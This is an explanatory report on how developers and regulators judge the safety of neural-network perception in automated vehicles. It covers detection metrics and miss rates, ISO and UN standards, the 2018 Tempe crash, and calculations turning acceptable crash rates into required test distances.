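# Validation evidence for neural perception in automated driving

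## What neural perception is and what counts as evidence that it is safe

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. Perception is the part that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of where the lanes run, what objects are nearby and what kind of object each one is. The rest of the system uses this description to predict how the objects will move and to choose a path among them, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the chosen path won't account for that person.

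Developers now build perception largely from deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of parameters that an algorithm tunes on example data. These networks far outperform earlier, hand-written vision programs, but it is difficult for a manufacturer to show that a function nobody wrote by hand is safe enough across the whole operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as road types, weather and light, in which the system is designed to operate.

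### From an image to a list of pedestrians

Pedestrian detection from a single camera is a common test case. *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) describes a typical modern design. A stack of layers converts a grid of pixel values into a coarser grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers that summarises the patch of image around it. For each cell, small output layers then compute a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian's centre, the person's height in the image, and a slight correction to the position. The software uses these to draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, and attaches the score as its confidence.

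Neighbouring cells often produce boxes for the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. The developer also sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it.

Training is supervised, meaning that it relies on human labels. Annotators draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large set of images. The network produces its own boxes, a loss function measures how far they are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the difference. Nobody enters a rule about what a person looks like. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) repeated this adjustment for up to 50,000 steps per detector in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*.

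### Counting the errors

An evaluator needs a rule for whether a detected box matches a labelled person. The rule usually uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) takes detections from the highest score to the lowest, pairs each with the label it overlaps most, and accepts the pair if the IoU is at least 0.5.

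If the label for a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a detection of the same size 10 pixels to the right has an IoU of 3,000/5,000, or 0.6, and counts as a match. At 20 pixels the IoU falls to 0.33, and the detection is scored as two errors, a missed label and a spurious box, although the detector plainly responded to someone.

A matched detection is a true positive (TP). A detection without a matching label is a false positive (FP), and a label without a matching detection is a false negative (FN), in other words a missed pedestrian. The basic metrics are ratios of these counts:

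- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of detections that are real;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the network finds;
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share that it fails to find, which equals 1 − recall.

Precision and recall can differ widely, and neither measures how dangerous an error is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene from KITTI, a public driving dataset, in which the network detected five objects correctly, missed four and made no false detections. Precision was 5/5, or 100%, and recall was 5/9, or 55.6%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist, but recall counts that miss the same as the others. The paper's metric, which weights each miss by how dangerous a collision would be, gives the scene a score of 0. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) similarly objects that standard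 benchmarks based on overlap or distance treat many kinds of error alike, regardless of the danger.

Miss rate also depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 labelled pedestrians from 31 European cities. The small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector without pedestrian-specific training, missed 5.9% of them with no threshold and 62.0% at a threshold of 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, the miss rate rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A low threshold lets through more false positives, and a car that brakes suddenly for a pedestrian who isn't there endangers the traffic around it. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often quote a log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine fixed levels of false positives, from 0.01 to 1 per image.

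### Why ordinary software evidence falls short

With conventional software, safety engineers write requirements, break them into smaller ones, trace each to lines of code and test the code against it. The aviation standard DO-178C relies on this tracing. ISO 26262, the most widespread safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions such as a software bug or a broken sensor. As Feifel points out, a network can process every image without any such fault and still miss a person in front of the car. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a design weakness that can cause harm without any part breaking. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers such weaknesses, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

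In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch explain where these insufficiencies come from, listing fourteen "safety concerns" in four groups.

| Group | Concern | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limited specifiability | Nobody can describe the ODD in full detail |
| | Insufficient coverage | Finite data leave gaps, above all for rare events |
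| | Shift over time | Seasons, fashions, vehicles and ageing sensors change the input |
| Data | Leakage | Test data resemble training data too closely |
| | Poor labels | Wrong labels corrupt both training and testing |
| | Bias | Some groups or situations are scarce in the data |
| | Domain mismatch | Development data come from other places, cameras or simulators |
| Network | Model-building choices | Design decisions have side effects that tests may not reveal |
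| | Uncertainty | Confidence scores are unreliable |
| | Brittleness | Small changes in the input cause large changes in the output |
| | Incomprehensibility | People cannot follow how the network reaches a result |
| Evaluation | Misalignment | Intended, specified and actual behaviour differ |
| | Safety-agnostic metrics | Averages give every error the same weight |
| | Rare cases | Performance in the long tail is unknown |

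Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that the entries overlap, and the list describes problems without ranking or solving them. It is still a useful guide to what test results can leave out.

The most fundamental of these problems is specifying what the system must recognise. An engineer can name wheelchair users, children and people carrying umbrellas, but cannot list the practically infinite combinations of pixels that could depict them. Labelled images therefore have to serve in place of a definition of "pedestrian", and they are a sample from a world that keeps changing. When electric scooters appeared, many datasets contained none, and a detector would generally have classed their riders as pedestrians.

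A reviewer cannot make up for this by inspecting the network, because it learns its own features and most of them mean nothing to a human. That leaves mainly statistical tests of a black box. In one example, Feifel added speckled noise to a street image, and a state-of-the-art detector then failed to detect the pedestrian directly in front of the car. Confidence scores are a poor warning of such failures because they tend to be badly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the detection is right nine times in ten.

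Average miss rates also depend on which pedestrians are counted. On CityPersons, a public benchmark of city street images, researchers usually quote results for a "reasonable" subset: pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel, Franke and colleagues collected published results for ten detectors from 2018 to 2022. Log-average miss rates on this subset ranged from 8.7% to 11.0%. For the nine detectors that also had results on heavily hidden pedestrians, the rates on those pedestrians ranged from 32.6% to 53.3%. One of their images shows that the subset can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car.

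Khoshkdahan and colleagues found similar gaps in their larger sample. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for side-on pedestrians, who are often crossing the road, than for those facing away. It was about 21 points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, as happens behind a parked car.

A weakness of this kind does harm only under certain circumstances. Abrecht and colleagues describe a chain in which a concern produces a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition on the road then exposes the insufficiency and the network's output is wrong, which may lead to hazardous behaviour. Their example is a type of stop sign missing from the training data. The car may drive on if the network overlooks the sign, but it stops and no harm follows if the network mistakes the sign for another that also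 requires a stop.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 converted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had computed.

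| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
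| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software dropped the object's tracking history, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the system finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. By then hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

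The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it named Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The car combined lidar, radar and cameras, so the case is not evidence about camera networks alone. It does show that some reassuring facts can be weak evidence of safety. The system reported no sensor or system failure. It detected an object 5.6 seconds ahead, which a test that ignored the object's class would have counted as a success. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that total doesn't show how often it had encountered somebody walking a bicycle across the road at night.

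### When a test result becomes evidence

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the system, including its specification, is fit for the roads on which it will drive. The emergency logic in Tempe withheld braking as designed, so it would have passed verification even though the design was inadequate. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history and to allow for people crossing mid-block. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and braked in time. The simulation was a good check of the repair, but it used a scene whose outcome everyone already knew.

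In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe (2023) classifies testing, formal analysis and inspection as verification, and long endurance drives as validation. This distinction is harder to maintain for neural networks because the labelled data make up most of their specification. A high test-set score verifies that the network's outputs mostly match the labels, but validation is needed to check whether the test set resembles real road conditions.

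A test result becomes evidence once somebody ties it to a claim, a defined population of scenes and a stated uncertainty. Schwalbe's conditions for a performance claim are similar: the right metric, statistical significance for the claim in question, representative test data, and explicit assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system.

The choice of test images matters as much as the choice of metric. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) tested one unchanged detector on three differently selected sets of images and reported a miss rate of 87.3% among frames selected to be difficult. That figure is quite good evidence that the selection method finds failures, but it would be absurd as an estimate for ordinary driving. The 8.7% on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons also comes from a filtered set of images, but that filter removes hard cases.

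### A running example

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company has built a pedestrian detector that uses a front camera and is intended for city driving at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night. The company has 1,000 human-labelled encounters. In each encounter, the car passes one pedestrian over 30 frames, so there are 30,000 frames in all.

Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 3,000 of those frames (also an invented figure), a frame-level miss rate of 10%. It may have missed three scattered frames in every encounter, which software that tracks objects over time could probably fill in, or it may have missed 100 pedestrians from the first frame to the last. The frame-level miss rate is the same in both cases, so the company counts encounters. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so 30,000 of them provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials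 would.

The company must also decide when a detection comes too late. Feifel puts the emergency braking distance from 50 km/h at 48 metres, assuming poor grip and 0.4 seconds of processing. The values he lists give 45 metres, so the figure is rough. A usable claim might then be that, within the ODD, the detector finds a clearly visible pedestrian in the car's path before the car comes within that distance in all but a stated share of encounters, at a stated confidence level.

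The tolerable share depends on what standards and regulators require the company to show, and on how an acceptable crash rate translates into a number of tests. The company then sorts its recordings into clusters using embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar scenes close together. It measures how much of the ODD its tests cover and generates scenes that the recordings lack. Human labels are expensive, so it estimates error rates from as few labels as it can. It also searches for the kinds of scene in which the detector fails. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

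## What standards and regulations ask developers to show

The main standards and regulations mostly leave the developer to choose a measure and a threshold, and to justify both. They do not give the company in the running example a tolerable miss rate. Industry committees write the standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulations are law and determine whether a manufacturer may sell an automated vehicle or run it without a driver.

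### Faults, design limits and AI

ISO 26262 deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. A higher rating brings stricter rules for design and testing. For a pedestrian detector, this work produces evidence that the camera, chip and code run the network as its designers intended.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers functional insufficiencies. Developers sort scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the team already knows about them. They reduce the known hazards by improving the design or narrowing the ODD, and they search for unknown ones until they can argue that few remain. They can repeatedly stage a known hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van at night, but not one that nobody has thought of.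 Guidance from the University of York concludes that simulation and similar methods can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions but are weaker evidence about unknown ones, so developers will always need some tests with real vehicles.

Under ISO 21448, the developer also sets an acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk it judges tolerable, and a validation target, which is a measurable test result that would show the system meets the criterion. The standard does not give a value for either, and deriving the target from the criterion requires a separate calculation.

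Faults and design limits can also combine, as when a camera's lens is smeared and the sun is low. DGITM (2023), the French government's transport directorate, describes scenarios as a way to find dangerous combinations of malfunctions and traffic hazards. A team that applies the two standards separately could miss these combinations.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI components. Each developer builds an assurance argument for its own project, which is a reasoned case, with evidence, that the AI component is safe in its role. Its drafters judged that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and changes too fast, for anyone to write a detailed method for reaching an acceptably low risk. The older standards still cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. ISO already lists the document for revision.

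Some of its requirements are nonetheless firm. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a developer must:

- trace every AI safety requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error;
- report to the vehicle's safety team any conditions in which the AI system fails its requirements;
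- manage each dataset from collection to maintenance, and analyse it for gaps that could make the system unsafe;
- give every test case a pass/fail criterion, and test the component both alone and as part of the larger system.

So every test needs a pass mark, but the developer decides what it is.

The US standard UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous product. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) cites it in connection with the safety case for an automated driving system (ADS). UL 4600 centres its evaluation on that case and lists topics for it to address, including machine learning. The standard does not prescribe a particular test method or a pass mark for perception.

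### A worked example: detecting stop signs

Hawkins, a safety researcher at York, wrote the use case for the British Standards Institution (BSI). It describes a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The numbers in the use case are examples, not limits set by ISO/PAS 8800.

The developer starts with the vehicle and decides how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs it expects to pass gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. With invented figures of 200 signs and one tolerable miss, the limit would be 0.5% per sign. The developer then considers how many frames show each sign, how many detections the vehicle needs before it acts, and how far it takes to stop comfortably on a bad surface. This analysis leads to three safety requirements for the network:

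- it detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres;
- where there is no stop sign, it reports none in more than 99% of frames;
- it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% figure applies to frames, although the analysis began with whole signs. As in the running example, the permitted misses could be scattered frames or every frame of some signs. Hawkins does expect the system architect to specify how many frames the vehicle must detect each sign in. A pedestrian detector needs a similar written requirement.

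Next, the developer translates the safety requirements into a metric that engineers can measure on a dataset. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the object classes. The network must score at least 0.90. This single score reflects missed signs, false signs and badly placed signs, so the developer has to show that 0.90 is high enough to meet all three requirements.

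The weakest step in the example is linking the mAP score to the 1.2-metre limit. Hawkins proposes showing that a box overlap poor enough to fail the mAP requirement also breaks the distance limit. But the safety argument requires the reverse, that placing a sign more than 1.2 metres out causes a failure on the mAP requirement. Otherwise, a network could pass while misplacing signs. Even if the reverse were shown, a network could have a good average score and still make a few large errors.

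The network must also maintain its score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of daylight, sign occlusion and sign damage. The developer derives the data requirements from these conditions.

| Data requirement | How the developer meets it in the example |
|---|---|
| Images represent what the vehicle's camera will record | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
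| All signs occur on UK roads | The images come from Germany, and staff remove signs that the UK does not use |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers receive training, and reviewers check random samples |
| Every type of sign has equally many images | Rare wildlife warnings become one class, and surplus speed-limit signs go |
| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy rain |

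The last requirement is hard to meet because it calls for so many images. The listed conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so covering every combination for all 43 classes of sign would take at least 74,304 images. The dataset has about 52,000. Hawkins requires only viable combinations, but a developer would still have to merge categories or generate a great many images to satisfy the requirement as written. The German images also need more scrutiny than a check for foreign signs, because road layouts and backgrounds differ too.

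For verification, people who did not work on the network assemble a separate dataset. They add images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that experts consider hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The stated aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The developer adds artificial haze to the images until the network fails, and the chosen model keeps its mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is useful evidence of a margin, but to support the comparison with a human, someone would have to relate that haze level to visibility on a real road and measure how well people see signs under the same conditions.

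### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Both cover the whole automated driving system (ADS), and their technical requirements match.

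Under the common approach described in Inside Global Tech's legal commentary *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer does this with an audited safety management system (the company's processes for finding and controlling risk) and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single performance metric. Japan's delegate, who presented the drafts in March, explained that they rely more on these elements and on monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN documents on vehicle rules.

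The human benchmark, a competent and careful driver, is open to interpretation. Under a proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define such a driver, and no one approach would be presumed better.

Coverage, the degree to which the tests represent the conditions and behaviours that matter, has a prominent place in Regulation 185. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs:

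- Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) requires verification and validation plans that explain how the manufacturer selects scenarios to cover the ODD and its boundaries reasonably. The plans must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement.
- Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, the assessor checks whether virtual, track and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case.
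- Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) makes reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries, a condition for a robust safety case.
- Annex 7 allows manufacturers to measure coverage both on the scenarios they put into the tests and on the driving abilities the system demonstrates.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, says in its summary that miles driven are "not evidence". That goes further than these paragraphs, which count road testing as one of three sources of evidence. However, a manufacturer that reports a mileage or a number of simulations must also give a metric and a target. The paragraphs don't define "reasonable", so the manufacturer proposes a figure and the assessor decides whether to accept it.

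Combining results from the three kinds of test could hide a gap in the evidence about perception. The University of York describes simulations that test decision-making on an abstract representation of the driving situation. In these simulations, the planner receives a list of objects and the detector never processes an image. If the company ran, say, 10,000 simulated night crossings this way, its scenario coverage would look excellent, but it would have no new evidence about detecting pedestrians at night. Developers who report a combined coverage figure should therefore state which parts of the system each test exercised.

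GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, that is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply both texts consistently. It covers test environments and the structure of safety cases, among other subjects. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed during drafting that assessors consider four aspects of coverage and how they depend on each other: the operational environment, the system's driving abilities, the types of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road. A footnote to the proposal acknowledges that no single aspect can robustly document coverage. Manufacturers still have to decide how much coverage of each aspect is enough.

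Other drafting proposals take a similar approach. One, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose for testing the system's fallback response and how many they ran. The revision removed references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. A proposal on representative testing does encourage manufacturers to supply calculations, but for the number of human participants, not the number of scenarios.

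An earlier draft of the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, states that the guidance adds no requirements and that the regulations remain the only authoritative texts. WP.29 has not yet adopted the guidance but may do so in March 2027, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Where the UN texts stand in law

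GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that GTR 26 entered the UN's Global Registry on 24 June 2026, by a consensus vote of twelve parties with three abstentions. It does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety agency, each party is expected to start a process to bring all or part of the text into national law, and a party that finds it cannot do so tells WP.29 why.

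Regulation 185 is legally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) circulated it to the treaty's parties in a notice dated 30 July 2026, which opened a six-month objection period. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within that time, and it would enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 or shortly after. It will not bind parties that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month after the June vote, which does not match the formal notice.

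### The EU, China, Britain and the United States

Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. It combines performance requirements and tests with documents from the manufacturer, which must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has added guidance on safety targets and acceptance criteria, including possible metrics for a safety threshold. A 2026 amendment removes the limit on production numbers for automated valet parking, where vehicles move very slowly, and brings the rules closer to the UN framework.

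China is more prescriptive. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 covers systems that need a human to take over on request (Level 3) and systems that can bring the vehicle to safety on their own (Level 4). China's delegate told a UN meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, for example, if the human fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. China published the standard on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

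The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation in June on ten proposed principles. They include responding to hazards proactively, interacting safely with vulnerable road users and adapting to road and weather conditions. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should represent comparable places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The benchmark is a "careful and competent" human driver, which the Department considers a higher standard than the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that do not tire. Industry respondents said nobody had defined a measurable higher standard.

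The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Its main reason is that British pilots will be too small for some time to show with statistical significance whether a vehicle meets such a target. The Department cites a US comparison by the robotaxi company Waymo that covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Crash risk also varies by type of road, and local collision records are not always reliable.

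The United States supported GTR 26, but open-ended safety cases fit poorly with its legal system. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, pointed out that federal law therefore requires safety standards in objective, measurable terms. Manufacturers would find it hard to certify "reasonable coverage" unless someone defined it. For now, NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and on verification and validation, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

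### What approval leaves open

Critics such as Eriksson object that EU approval leaves uncertainty about a system's safety unresolved. This objection is especially strong for perception. An assessor can examine a manufacturer's reasoning and run confirmatory tests, but a few dozen staged crossings are very unlikely to expose a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the manufacturer also picks the coverage metric and the target, the assessor may be checking careful evidence against criteria chosen for the manufacturer's convenience.

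Regulators respond that no test before release could remove this uncertainty, so they must keep monitoring vehicles afterwards. The Department for Transport points out that collision statistics for a new vehicle do not exist when an official has to authorise it. British law will require a yearly public report on how authorised vehicles perform. Under the UN texts, manufacturers must monitor and report on their vehicles in service, and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN text on AI, a retrained network counts as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again before sending it to vehicles.

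Because crashes are rare, monitoring also relies on warning signs such as near misses. The European Commission tested two candidate measures on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, the time until impact if nobody changes speed or course, scored 0.832. Both measures worked well on recorded data, but a vehicle in service that calculates distances from its own perception cannot log a near miss with a pedestrian it never detected. To find those cases, the manufacturer needs an independent record, such as data from a second sensor or human review of stored video.

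## From an acceptable crash rate to a number of tests

A short calculation turns an acceptance criterion into a validation target, but modest changes to its assumptions can multiply the amount of testing required by ten or a hundred.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm list four principles that developers use to justify a criterion under ISO 21448:

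- "Globally at least as good" (GAMAB, from the French): the new system is no more dangerous than the driver or system it replaces.
- Positive risk balance: the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- "As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP): the developer keeps reducing the risk until further effort would be out of proportion.
- Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM): the system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

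The developer then splits the overall criterion into targets for each class of scenario. The first two principles need a benchmark, usually a crash rate for human drivers. The standard's worked example starts with one.

### The braking example

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows an example from the annexes of ISO 21448 in which automatic emergency braking may brake hard for an object that isn't there, causing the car behind to hit the vehicle. The errors in this example are false positives, but the same method works for missed pedestrians.

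The system's rate of needless braking must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is strict because most needless braking does not end in a collision. However, it is also lenient because it assumes that emergency braking could prevent every rear-end collision, which it cannot.

Traffic statistics supply the average distance between collisions:

B = M / A

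M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. With invented figures of 700 billion km and 350,000 collisions, B is 2 million km. If the statistics are uncertain, the standard suggests using the high estimate of M and the low estimate of A, which makes B longer and the test harder to pass. The developer can also add a safety factor.

The next step assumes that needless braking follows a Poisson distribution, meaning that events happen one at a time, independently, and at a constant average rate per kilometre. If a system brakes needlessly once per distance B on average, the probability that it drives a distance D without doing so is e^(−D/B). The developer wants a system this bad to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, so D must be at least −ln(0.05) × B, or about 3.0 B. In the invented country, that is 6 million km without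 needless braking.

A developer who drives further can allow for a few needless braking events. The last column below applies the same formula to a system that brakes needlessly at half the allowed rate.

| Events allowed | Distance for 95% confidence | Chance that a system twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 B | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74 B | 32% |
| 2 | 6.30 B | 39% |

A developer who chooses the shortest test is therefore unlikely to pass unless the system is far better than the limit. The developer must also choose the row in advance. If an event occurs at 2.5 B, the team can't extend the test to 4.74 B, because a second chance to pass makes it more likely that a bad system will pass. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a team that modifies the system after a failure has to start a new test.

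The confidence level is another choice, and ISO 21448 does not prescribe one. Its example uses 67%, which requires 1.1 B, whereas 99% requires 4.6 B. A report of a distance driven without an event therefore means little unless it also gives the confidence level.

### Fatal crashes

The same calculation gives a much larger distance for deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes B about 92 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that its vehicles do no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years.

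That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that, if the fleet's true death rate equals the human one, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to estimate that rate to within 20%. An estimate that precise needs data on about 96 deaths.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The correction to the headline figure is fair, but the report's conclusion is about evidence before release, and few developers could run that many cars before selling them.

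Less severe outcomes take fewer miles to test because they are more common. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. The British Department for Transport cites 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving. Human drivers at the average US rate would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even the absence of any deaths would be weak evidence about the rate of fatal crashes.

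### From kilometres to encounters

Most of those miles contain no pedestrian in the car's path and so provide no evidence about whether the detector would find one. An annex of ISO 21448 therefore splits the rate of harmful misses into two factors:

misses per km = encounters per km × probability of a miss in an encounter

Suppose the company in the running example tolerates one collision caused by a missed pedestrian per 10 million km, and its cars meet a pedestrian in their path once per 1,000 km. (Both figures are invented.) If every miss led to a collision, the detector could miss 1 in 10,000 encounters.

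Some misses end harmlessly because the pedestrian stops or steps back. If only one miss in ten led to a collision, the limit would loosen to 1 in 1,000. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses similar reasoning for motorways, where it finds that severe misses can be roughly ten times as frequent as severe accidents because most occur when no dangerous situation has developed. The model assumes that misses do not depend on speed. This is doubtful because a fast car must detect objects further away, and detectors miss distant objects more often.

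Each extra factor also needs its own evidence. If the company bounds the encounter rate and the miss probability with 97.5% confidence each, the bound on their product holds with at least 95% confidence. The standard's method divides a criterion by the probability that an error causes harm, but Betschinske and colleagues note that it does not include confidence levels for the individual terms. These probabilities can also change with the system, because a more cautious car gets into different situations. The company has no good data on how often pedestrians step back, so it keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000.

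### Which misses matter

The company has to define a miss before it can count misses. A pedestrian missed at 100 metres and detected at 60 is in no danger from a car travelling at 50 km/h, but a half-second miss at 15 metres could be fatal.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score each miss by the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment while the object went undetected. For a person standing in the path, the formula reduces to

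a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h it gives the following values.

| Distance | Time to collision | Braking needed | Severity on their scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 m | 3.5 s | 2.2 m/s² | Moderate |
| 25 m | 1.8 s | 4.6 m/s² | Critical |
| 15 m | 1.1 s | 8.9 m/s² | Imminent |

Feifel assumes a slippery road for the 48-metre braking distance. On that road, tyres can slow the car at only about 2.9 m/s², so it could stop in time only in the first case.

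Kaul and colleagues applied the metric, and a matching one for false detections, to three systems that detect cars and trucks on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they set for a critical error. Time to collision alone would have been a poor filter, because it never fell below two seconds in 42% of the 3,237 misses that required braking above 3 m/s².

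The metric for false detections adds up unnecessary braking over time, so duration matters. One phantom object that lasted 24 frames and required gentle braking scored 17.5 m/s of lost speed, while another that required braking four times as hard but lasted three frames scored 9.5 m/s.

These scores still overstate the danger. The method first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but it has no map of the lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

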